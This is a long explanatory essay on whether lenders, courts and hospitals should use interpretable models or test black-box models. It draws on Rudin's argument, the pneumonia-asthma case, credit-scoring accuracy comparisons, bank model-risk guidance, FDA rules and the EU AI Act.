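A bank that scores applicants with a points table can see from the table why it refused someone. Some computer scientists therefore want lenders, courts and hospitals to use models that people can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. Cynthia Rudin makes the best-known argument for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

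### Why an imitation of a black box is sometimes wrong

Many post-hoc explanations are small models that imitate a large one. Rudin points out that if the small model always gave the same output as the black box, a bank could use the small model instead and would then have an interpretable model. If the two sometimes differ, the explanation is wrong in those cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether they are among them.

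An imitation can also match the original model's outputs while using different inputs. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS, a reoffending score whose formula is secret. ProPublica's model used race as an input, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so an imitation can predict the scores from race even if COMPAS ignores it.

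Black boxes also cause practical problems. Judges often have to combine a score with facts that the model ignores. COMPAS takes no account of the seriousness of the current crime, and a judge who could read the model would see this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If the people entering this information mistype 1% of it, more than half of the forms will contain an error.

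The argument about imitation works best against explanations that approximate the whole model. It doesn't apply to a statement such as "we would have approved the loan if your debts had been £15,000", which can be exactly true and which the bank can check by running the altered application. Rudin instead objects to such counterfactuals because the bank doesn't know which change the applicant would find easiest. Listing several changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, largely solves that problem. But even a correct list won't show the bank's validator how the model treats other applicants, whereas a readable model will.

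### The proposed duty

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if there is an interpretable model "with the same level of performance". Organisations that produce and sell black boxes could be held to account if an equally accurate interpretable model existed, and selling the black box might even count as false advertising. Black boxes would remain acceptable where no interpretable model performed as well. Rudin had not come across a high-stakes task that needed one, despite working on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, but accepts that such tasks may exist.

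She also offers a weaker version, in which organisations that introduce a black box must report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. They would then have to try those methods, and others could judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of readability.

To apply the stronger duty, a regulator must decide how much better an uninterpretable model has to perform before a company may use it. Suppose the bank's thousand trees predict default slightly better than its best points table. The bank may use the trees if any improvement is enough, but not if the regulator ignores small differences. How much the duty would change therefore depends on how large these differences usually are.

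### How developers build readable models

Rudin gives no single definition of an interpretable model, because what people can follow depends on the field. Developers usually make a model interpretable by restricting its form, and for data in tables they have three main ways to do this.

A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements that the user reads from the top until one applies. An algorithm called CORELS produced a list with three rules for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

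$$\text{share of training cases classified wrongly} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Older methods add conditions one at a time and may end up with 200 when five would be enough. CORELS uses mathematical results to rule out most lists without testing them, and took less than a minute to find the best list for the arrest data.

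A *sparse points table* uses few inputs and whole-number points. People have drawn up such tables by hand since at least 1928, but an algorithm called RiskSLIM can set the points from data. It balances accuracy against the number of inputs and gives each input between −10 and 10 points. In one of its tables for reoffending, which has five lines, people lose a point if they are 40 or over at release and gain one if they are 18 to 24. The totals correspond to risks of arrest from 11.9% to 95.3%.

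A *generalised additive model* is more flexible. It learns a separate curve for each input, which can rise, level off or fall, and adds up the results. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, a 2015 paper, also let some pairs of inputs have a joint effect. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p*, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

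The left side is the log odds, which the model converts to a probability at the end. The baseline β₀ is the starting value, each *f* with one input is a curve that the bank can plot, and each *f* with two inputs is a grid that it can show as a heat map. Here is an invented version for the refused loan, where *p* is the probability of default:

| Term | Debts of £20,000 | Debts of £15,000 |
|---|---|---|
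| Baseline | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| Income of £30,000 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| Debts | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Income and debts together | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Total log odds | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Probability of default | 38% | 18% |

The bank's original points table is also an additive model, with steps instead of curves and one joint term for low income and high debt. A widely used additive model, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), learns its curves from many small decision trees, each using only one input or one pair of inputs.

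Developers can use a black box to help build a readable model. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) uses SHAP to find the inputs that matter most to a complex credit model, then trains an EBM or another readable model on those inputs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained models to choose which pairs of inputs the readable model should combine. Errors in the explanation of the black box then matter less, because a bank would make its decisions with the readable model.

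### Why an accurate readable model may exist

Suppose the bank's best model misclassifies 10% of past borrowers, and the bank considers anything up to 10.5% equally good. All the models that meet this standard make up the *Rashomon set*. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. In symbols, the set contains every model *f* whose error *L*(*f*) is within a small margin ε of the lowest error:

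$$\{\,f : L(f) \le L_{\min} + \varepsilon\,\}$$

The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best. Rudin argues that when this set is large, it probably contains a readable model. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why by treating each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. A large Rashomon set has room for several separate balls of points. If every complex model has a simple model near it, then each ball contains a simple model, and that model is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the set.

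*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) states the two conditions: there must be enough noise in the world that many models are about equally good, and simple functions must be able to approximate complex ones. Loans plausibly meet the first condition. Some borrowers default because they fall ill or lose their jobs after the bank approves them, which no model can predict from the application.

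The argument doesn't guarantee that a developer will find the readable model, and a mathematically simple function may still be hard to read. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) suggests an easy check, which is to train several very different kinds of model. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

Having a large set of equally accurate models also has a drawback for applicants. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found that different ways of training additive models can produce equally accurate models that contradict each other. One model might refuse a loan mainly because of the applicant's income, while another might refuse it mainly because of debt, or approve it. Rudin considers this variety an advantage because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them, but the applicant may reasonably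 find it arbitrary. Black boxes have the same problem, though it is harder to see.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum model. The AUC is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for one who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

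Another model in the project, made of readable rules, learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that kept these patients alive.

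The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. If pregnant women also received extra care, a network might have learned to send them home too. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let them change the weight by hand.

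Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with 46 individual inputs and ten pairs of inputs on data from 14,199 of these patients. Its asthma graph again falsely showed a lower risk, but a doctor could delete or redraw that graph without retraining the rest of the model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. The 1990s project had missed both because the rule-based model had no rules about them. The heart rate graph also revealed that the data recorded a rate of zero for 91% of patients, apparently because staff had not measured it or had considered the result normal.

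Testing on held-out patients would not have exposed the asthma problem, because those patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, notes that the unrepaired model would suit a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen under existing care. The model is dangerous only when hospitals use it to decide what care to give.

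The case is good evidence that readable models help experts find mistakes they weren't looking for, but weaker evidence that only readable models can do so. A partial dependence plot of a neural network might also have revealed the asthma effect, if someone had thought to draw one and the plot was accurate. Even with a readable model, someone has to recognise the mistake. A doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a banker might not know whether to remove a penalty for applying late at night.

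### What readability costs in accuracy

The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s gave up some accuracy to get a model they could read. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether this is usually necessary. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an early finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In Rudin's work on New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models improved the results much more, because it helped the team find and correct errors in the data.

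Rudin compares how well COMPAS and the three-rule list predict reoffending, using data from Broward County, Florida. The two have similar rates of correct predictions, false positives and false negatives, though she gives no figures. This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it doesn't prove that interpretable models match the best black boxes, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites studies that compared machine learning methods directly and found that interpretable ones predicted reoffending about as well as the others.

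The evidence from credit scoring is more mixed. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well, and her team won a prize with an additive model.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, found larger differences in a sample of about 600,000 credit card applicants. The models predicted serious payment problems over the next two years. Logistic regression with 44 inputs had an AUC of 0.820, while XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, had an AUC of 0.871 with 652 inputs. Since the models differed in both form and inputs, the gap does not measure the loss of accuracy from readability alone. A small neural network with the same 44 inputs did worse than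 logistic regression, at 0.802. One company also submitted a model with 20 inputs, designed to be more interpretable. The six company models scored between 0.844 and 0.871, so even if this one scored lowest, it closed nearly half the gap between logistic regression and XGBoost.

Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, repeated the comparison for FinRegLab on accounts opened in 2018 and 2019, and tested the models on held-out months. XGBoost raised the AUC by 0.0178. With a 3% limit on the risk of default, logistic regression approved 65.2% of applicants and XGBoost approved 2.5 percentage points more. XGBoost also approved at least 9% fewer applicants who later defaulted. At higher risk limits, the gain in approvals shrank or disappeared.

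| Prediction | More readable model | AUC | Less readable model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive with pairs | 0.858 | LogitBoost | 0.849 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days (Caruana and colleagues) | Additive with pairs | 0.783 | LogitBoost | 0.784 |
| Credit card default (Blattner and Spiess) | Logistic regression | 0.820 | XGBoost | 0.871 |
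| Default on new accounts (Zhao and Cochran) | Logistic regression | 0.865 | XGBoost | 0.883 |

Neither FinRegLab study tested a boosted additive model such as EBM. Logistic regression did worst in both of Caruana's hospital comparisons, at 0.843 and 0.752, so part of the difference in credit scoring may come from using an old readable model rather than a good one. Rudin's reporting duty would require lenders to supply the missing comparison. The comparison matters to applicants because raising the approval rate by 2.5 percentage points gives loans to 25 more people in every 1,000 at the same level of risk.

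Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, compared methods much more broadly. They selected 51 datasets from 1,053 candidates and rated each method on the Elo scale used in chess. With each model tuned and several versions of it combined, EBM scored 1292, XGBoost 1446 and LightGBM, another tree-based method, 1532. At those ratings, EBM should lose to XGBoost on about 71% of datasets and to LightGBM on about 80%.

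Elo counts a narrow win the same as a wide one. TabArena's other measure, improvability, is the percentage by which a method's error would have to fall to match the best method's. It averaged 14.4% for EBM, 9.1% for XGBoost and 8.3% for LightGBM, so EBM's error was roughly 6% higher than XGBoost's. If XGBoost had an AUC of 0.88 on the bank's data, and we take error to be 1 minus AUC, EBM's AUC would be about 0.873. The loss of accuracy from using a readable model may be slightly larger, because a combination of several EBMs is harder to read than a single one.

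The best black boxes have since improved. Developers now pretrain neural networks on huge numbers of artificial tables, so the networks can make predictions for a new table without further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *TabAbax* that their pretrained network scored 1,676 on TabArena and that ten of the 99 methods ranked higher. Scores depend on which other methods are included, so we can't compare this one precisely with EBM's 2025 score, but the gap between EBM and the best black boxes has probably grown. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the pretrained model TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost, the strongest conventional method, on 13 of 14 datasets of loan defaults.

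Requiring a readable model can reduce accuracy, but for data in tables the loss is often small. It is likely to be largest when three or more inputs matter only in combination, since an additive model with pairwise terms can't represent such patterns. A bank has to measure the loss on its own data.

### Images and language

A points table works for inputs like income and debt because each one means something on its own. A short list of important pixels would not explain how a model classified a photograph, because a single pixel, like a single letter, means almost nothing.

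Rudin describes an alternative for images, a neural network built by Chen, Li and colleagues that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training images. It may classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training images. The network adds up these similarities to reach its answer, so the comparisons are part of the calculation rather than an explanation produced afterwards. Its accuracy was close to that of the black boxes the researchers based it on.

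This makes the last step readable, but the network still calculates the similarities in layers that people can't follow. Nobody has a readable model that can do what large language models do. Rudin's duty would therefore have little effect on general-purpose chatbots, because it applies only where a readable model performs equally well. It could still apply to a bank that uses a language model to assess loan applications, since a points table or an additive model might do that job just as well.

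### Length, opaque inputs, gaming and copying

An additive model can be too long to read. The one that Caruana and colleagues built to predict hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms. They suggest sorting the terms by how much each adds to a patient's risk, and say that often fewer than 100 matter for any one person. Rudin points out that a long model's individual decisions can have short explanations. Suppose a bank has hundreds of rules and refuses anyone who meets one of them, such as "at least four bad past debts". A refused applicant needs to see only that rule, but whoever validates the model has to check them all. Shortening the model can also cause problems. Chang and colleagues found that additive models with very few inputs can miss patterns and be unfair to small groups. Experiments can test separately whether simple models help people make better decisions.

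A readable formula also doesn't help if nobody understands its inputs. A table that adds 20 points for a poor score from a credit agency is easy to follow, but the agency's score may come from a black box. In the study by Blattner and Spiess, the data provider hid the names of some inputs from the companies that built models. Zhao and Cochran avoided this problem when they created 1,976 inputs from bank account records. They tried to define each one so that a lender could verify it and justify it in a refusal letter. A rule that requires interpretable models should therefore cover the inputs too.

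Applicants might also game a model they can read. Rudin answers that gaming is usually a sign of bad design, since the steps that improve a credit score should also make someone a safer borrower. This is true only if the model's inputs affect repayment, and she says elsewhere in the paper that predictive models need not reflect causes. For example, an applicant could borrow £5,000 from a relative, pay off part of the recorded debt and get the loan without being a safer borrower.

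Competitors can copy a short model as soon as they see it, which makes it hard to sell. Rudin concedes that companies charging for each prediction could lose their profits, and that too broad a requirement to use interpretable models might drive them out of useful work. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public, which might also attract universities and charities. This could work for courts and public hospitals, which need similar models. Private lenders compete partly on how well they judge risk, so they have less reason to pay for a model that their rivals can use. But a bank that builds its own model has less to lose from publishing it than a vendor does, because the bank earns money from loans rather than from selling scores.

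## The case for testing instead of explanation

Rudin would replace black boxes with models that people can read. Other writers, many of them in medicine, would keep a black box that performs better and put the effort into testing it. On this view, the bank must show that its scores predict default among the kinds of people who apply. Being able to explain why one applicant scored 70 matters much less.

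### Medicines that nobody could explain

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medical AI in 2019. Doctors treated pain with aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and it is still uncertain how it works. London argues that in medicine, evidence that a treatment works is often more reliable than the theory of why it works. A randomised trial, which assigns patients to treatments by chance, can show that a drug helps even if the theory that led to it was false.

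Treatments based on convincing explanations have also harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another of London's examples, researchers gave people at high risk of lung cancer large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A. They stopped the trial early because these people had more cancer and more deaths than the comparison group.

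London accepts that it is reasonable to expect structural engineers to explain their designs, because they know almost all the causes that determine whether a bridge will stand. Doctors know far less about disease, and machine learning models add a further problem because they learn associations, which may not be causes. One model linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of returning to hospital. Staff who knew this still wouldn't know how to keep a patient well, and they might mistake the association for a cause. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless patients gain something in return for the lost accuracy.

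London wants regulators to treat these systems somewhat like drugs, which they approve for particular conditions. Hospitals could use a system only for tasks on which developers had tested it. Developers would use data from several places and look for conditions in which the system's accuracy drops. A trial would then compare the system with existing care and measure outcomes that matter to patients. London considers the pneumonia model accurate at predicting deaths under existing care, but untested for deciding who should get care.

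Testing a lending model the way drugs are tested would take more evidence than banks usually have, because a bank learns whether people repay only if it approved them. To run something like a drug trial, it would have to lend to a random sample of applicants the model would refuse and count how many repaid. A model can also become less accurate when it moves to another bank or when the economy changes, whereas a drug is the same substance in every hospital.

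Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, reach a conclusion similar to London's from a narrower premise. They argue that today's explanation methods can't reliably support decisions about individual patients, and they caution against requiring clinical models to be explainable. They recommend validating models thoroughly, both on data from the hospitals that supplied the training data and on data from elsewhere. Better explanation methods could answer their objection but not London's, because even a perfect explanation of a model might reveal only associations.

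### The opaque surgeon

In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked people to imagine having cancer and choosing between an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but can't explain how it works and a human surgeon who cures 80%. He asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. He has also pointed out, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, that people recognise a handwritten number without being able to explain how.

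Most people would probably choose the AI surgeon, but the example assumes that we know the cure rates and that they apply to the patient choosing. Suppose 10% of patients have a rare type of tumour. The AI could cure only 45% of these patients and 95% of the rest, which still averages 90%. If the human surgeon cures 80% of both groups, patients with the rare tumour should choose the human. Testing can reveal this, but only if someone thinks to separate the two groups and has enough cases of the rare tumour.

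### How US bank supervisors approach testing

Banks were testing models long before the current debate about AI. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, jointly issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 11-7. The guidance identified two sources of model risk. A model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. A bank that used its personal loan model to assess small businesses would run the second risk even if every personal loan score were accurate.

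The main safeguard is *effective challenge*, meaning criticism by informed, objective people who can get the model changed. It requires incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on launching the loan model has the wrong incentives, and one whose warnings the lending department can ignore has no influence. The supervisors expected that validators would generally have no part in building or using the model.

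To check conceptual soundness, validators reviewed the evidence behind every choice in the model, including its theory, and compared it with alternatives. In the loan case, they would ask why the developers chose income and debt, and whether the training data resembled the bank's own customers. They would also change several inputs at once to look for unexpected interactions, such as debt mattering only for people with low incomes.

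For outcomes analysis, suppose the model predicts that 5% of borrowers who score between 50 and 59 will default within two years, and the bank has lent to 1,000 of them. It should expect 50 defaults. If borrowers default independently of one another, the number will fall within this range about 95% of the time:

$$50 \pm 1.96\sqrt{1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 50 \pm 13$$

If 80 people default, the validators have to find out whether the model omitted something important or whether conditions changed. Borrowers don't default independently in a recession, so the true range is wider. The comparison, called back-testing, must also use a period that the developers did not use to build the model. This is slow for loans because the bank has to wait two years for the result. The 2011 guidance therefore also recommended early warning measures, which for loans could include missed payments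 in the first months.

Under the 2011 guidance, monitoring included tracking how often staff overrode the model and how those cases turned out. If loan officers often override the model to approve people who score above 60, and those people repay, the model probably needs revising.

### What changed in 2026

On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The table compares the 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC with the Federal Reserve's copy of the new guidance.

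| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual soundness | Review the theory, assumptions, data and calculations, and compare alternatives | Review the design, data choices and developers' tests; other assessments may be more practical than reviewing theory |
| Outcomes analysis | Use a range of tests, with back-testing for suitable models | Choose an approach that suits the model's objectives, method and data |
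| Monitoring | Monitor continually and review each model at least once a year | Set the frequency according to the model, the data and its materiality |
| Effective challenge | Critics need the right incentives, competence and influence | Critics need expertise, enough independence and the standing to bring about changes |
| Materiality | Apply more rigour where models strongly affect decisions or finances | Judge each model by its purpose and exposure; simply identifying and monitoring immaterial ones may be enough |
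| Documentation | Write enough for an outsider to understand the model | Keep "adequate" documentation, with few details on what it should contain |

*Materiality* means how much a model matters to the bank. Under the new guidance, it depends on exposure, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects, and on purpose, such as managing financial risk. A model that approves most of a bank's loans would rate high on both. A bank could class a model that predicts demand for branded pens as immaterial and check now and then whether that had changed.

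The change to conceptual soundness affects black boxes most directly. A validator can't compare a thousand decision trees with an economic theory of default, because the developers didn't start from one. The 2026 text says that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. The validator might plot how the score changes with debt, or run the same applications through a logistic regression and investigate where the two models differ most. Since the text offers these two approaches as examples, a validator could choose benchmarking and use no explanation method.

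However, agreement with a benchmark is limited evidence. In 2011 the supervisors warned that a close match could give a bank a false degree of comfort. If the developers trained both loan models on years of low unemployment, both may underestimate defaults in a recession.

Banks don't have to follow the new guidance either. It contains no enforceable standards, and "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism." Supervisors can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its examiners' handbook on model risk and its 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It doesn't cover generative AI, and the agencies plan to ask for information on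 how banks use AI.

This makes the guidance a weaker model for replacing explanation with testing. London's proposal depends on regulators who keep untested systems out of use, much as drug regulators do with untested drugs. If a bank can decide for itself how thoroughly to test its loan model, dropping the demand for explanation could leave applicants with neither explanations nor thorough testing to protect them.

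The guidance also protects the bank more than it protects applicants. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A bank that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses only the profit on one loan, so it has little reason to look hard for such mistakes. The definition of a model also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If a manager drew up the bank's points table from experience, the table might fall outside the guidance and go untested, even though it is perfectly readable.

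### A legal choice between review and testing

US law makes explanation and testing partial alternatives for software that advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, this software does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic tests and monitoring equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
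- It supports or gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails one of these conditions may be a device. In that case the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require its maker to show that it is safe and effective before selling it.

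A program that recommends drugs for high blood pressure might list the patient's readings, other conditions and current medicines, and quote the guideline it followed. A doctor can check each step, so the program can meet the fourth condition. Another program might feed 500 items from the patient's record into a neural network and display only the name of a drug. The doctor can't check the reasoning, so the maker will probably have to satisfy the FDA that the program works.

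The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules in such cases if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The condition about independent review remains. The FDA recommends that developers describe the software's logic, data and validation in plain language, so test results can be part of what the doctor reviews. It also considers whether the doctor has time for a review, which is unlikely in an emergency.

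Neither route guarantees good evidence. A doctor may agree with every step of a recommendation and still not know whether patients treated that way do better. Software exempt from the device rules needs no FDA review, however poorly it predicts. Under FDA review, most AI devices have reached the US market because their makers showed that they were substantially equivalent to an existing device, which often requires far less evidence than the trials London wants.

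Software that reads scans fails the first condition, so an explanation can't exempt it from regulation either. The law requires these systems to be regulated even if a doctor reviews their output.

### What the EU AI Act requires in writing

The EU will require more than testing for listed high-risk systems, which include credit scoring. From December 2027, providers will have to test these systems, document them and give deployers enough information to interpret the outputs. If our bank buys its loan model from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer.

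Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before it puts the system on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must allow authorities to assess whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV lists the minimum contents, which include:

- the system's purpose, versions, and hardware and software requirements
- its general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what it optimises for, and any trade-offs the developers made
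- where the training data came from, and how the developers selected, labelled and cleaned it
- the tests for accuracy, robustness and possible discrimination, with logs and with reports that the people responsible have dated and signed
- the system's limits, including its accuracy for particular groups and foreseeable unintended results
- the arrangements for human oversight, risk management and monitoring after sale

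For the loan model, the vendor would have to record why it chose default within two years as the target and how accurate the scores are for groups such as young or self-employed borrowers. It would not have to use a model that anyone can read. Small companies can provide the same information in a simplified form.

Article 13 requires the vendor to design the system so that deployers such as the bank can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions. The instructions must state the accuracy the bank can expect, the circumstances that could create risks, the input data the system needs and the measures for human oversight. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.

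Because of the words "where applicable", a vendor whose model produces no explanation for individual scores could argue that it has nothing to describe, though it must still make the output interpretable. A loan officer who knows what a score of 70 means and when not to trust it can interpret the score without knowing what produced it. The Act therefore requires a detailed account of how developers built and tested a model, but requires less certainty about why it gave a particular output. Articles 11 and 13 don't entitle the applicant to any of these documents, so the applicant needs other rights to get reasons.

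### Outputs that prove themselves

Testing instead of explanation works best when someone can check each output directly. Mathematics now offers an example in Lean, a programming language and proof checker. A mathematician or an AI system writes a proof in Lean as a series of formal steps, and a small program checks that each step follows from the rules. If the proof passes, it makes no difference how its author found it.

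So people can accept a proof from an AI system without understanding the system. They still have to confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the theorem they care about, because Lean checks the proof only against that statement.

A correct proof may still leave mathematicians dissatisfied. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The computer checked more cases than a person could work through by hand. Fields Medal winner William Thurston argued in 1994 that the controversy over this proof reflected mathematicians' desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about its correctness. The ideas in one proof often help with other problems, and a proof that nobody can follow is much less useful for this.

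This objection leaves checked proofs as certain as before, but it shows that people want explanations for more than one reason. Checking an output tells them only whether it is correct. Similarly, even if a bank could prove that its model was right about loan applicants, they would still want to know what to change.

Few decisions about people allow this kind of check. No program can confirm today that an applicant will default in two years, and if the bank refuses the loan, nobody will ever find out whether the applicant would have defaulted. But the bank can check any counterfactual in its refusal letter by running the altered application through its system.

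### A sepsis model that passed its first tests

Most models fall between these extremes. People can test them on past cases but can't verify each new output. A model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how such tests can mislead. Epic, a US supplier of hospital record systems, developed the model, and hundreds of hospitals used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

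In 2021, University of Michigan researchers led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays. The model's AUC was only 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, and at the hospital's chosen alert level, the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, so staff had many false alarms to deal with.

The choice of test may explain part of the gap. A warning is useful only if it arrives before doctors recognise the problem, so Wong's team counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the AUC rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. An AUC that includes those later scores can be calculated correctly and still overstate how useful the warnings are.

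Supporters of testing can reasonably cite this case, since a better test exposed the failure and no explanation was needed. But the test came after hospitals had relied on the model. It also required researchers who were independent of Epic and had access to thousands of patient records. An applicant who suspects that a bank's model is inaccurate has no independent researchers to test it and no access to comparable records.

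### What tests can miss

Data can change after a test, for example when a recession begins. Monitoring will eventually reveal this, but perhaps only after thousands of bad decisions. Retraining on newer data creates a new model, which needs its own tests. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to tiny changes in the training data, even in its order.

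Explanations are not a dependable remedy when a model is given unfamiliar data or works less well for some groups. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes how people turn to post-hoc explanations to restore confidence in these cases, but finds that the explanations can be unstable and may not reflect the model's logic, which adds uncertainty.

Even a large test can miss rare failures. If a validator tries *n* independent cases and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence. A clean test on 3,000 loan applications is therefore compatible with one serious failure per 1,000 applications. At that rate, a bank that decides 200,000 applications a year could make about 200 serious mistakes annually.

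An average can also hide failures that are common within a small group. If 2% of applicants are self-employed and the model misjudges 40% of them, those errors add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. Separate results for the self-employed would reveal the problem, but validators can't test every group, and the smallest groups have the least data. Inspecting the model might show them which groups to test, for example if it treats irregular income as a missed payment.

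A model may also be right for the wrong reason, like the newsgroup classifier that relied on message headers. Testing it on data from another source may expose such a shortcut, but only if that data lacks the misleading pattern. Suppose a dishonest broker works at one branch of a bank, and a loan model learns to treat applications from that branch as risky. The model could pass tests on records from that period and still penalise honest applicants after the broker leaves.

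Finally, testing requires a right answer to compare the system's output with. *To explain or not to explain* notes that clinicians sometimes don't agree on one, and reports this as an argument against explainability, because explanations would then need an amount of detail that may be unfeasible. But the disagreement is at least as big a problem for testing, because if specialists disagree about a diagnosis, for example, the system's error rate depends on which specialist supplies the answers.

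Some decisions involve values as well as facts. Researchers can test a model's predictions of which patients would survive longest with a donated organ, but no test can show whether the organ should go to the patient who would live longest or to the one who has waited longest. *“Just” Accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands explainability when AI helps to allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who doesn't get the organ can dispute the principle behind the decision only if someone states it. Similarly, a test can estimate the chance that a borrower will default, but it can't determine how much risk the bank should accept or which personal facts it may fairly use.

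### Whether people meet the standard

Supporters of testing often reply that people can't explain their decisions well either. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators overestimate how transparent people are and so hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. The paper quotes a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven, dishevelled one. A credit checker who favoured the well-dressed applicant would probably cite income and debts, and might sincerely believe those were the reasons.

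Phillips and colleagues at NIST reviewed psychological research and similarly concluded that people's explanations of their own judgments are "largely unreliable". In studies of *choice blindness*, researchers lead participants to believe that they made a choice they never made, and many then give reasons for it. People are also inaccurate when they report which facial features they use to recognise someone. Having to explain a decision can make it worse, because experts do part of their work automatically and putting that part into words interferes with their performance.

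Phillips and colleagues found that people often know when they have made an error, and that their confidence in a particular decision predicts its accuracy better than chance. So when a loan officer says they are unsure about a decision, that may be more informative than the reasons they give for it.

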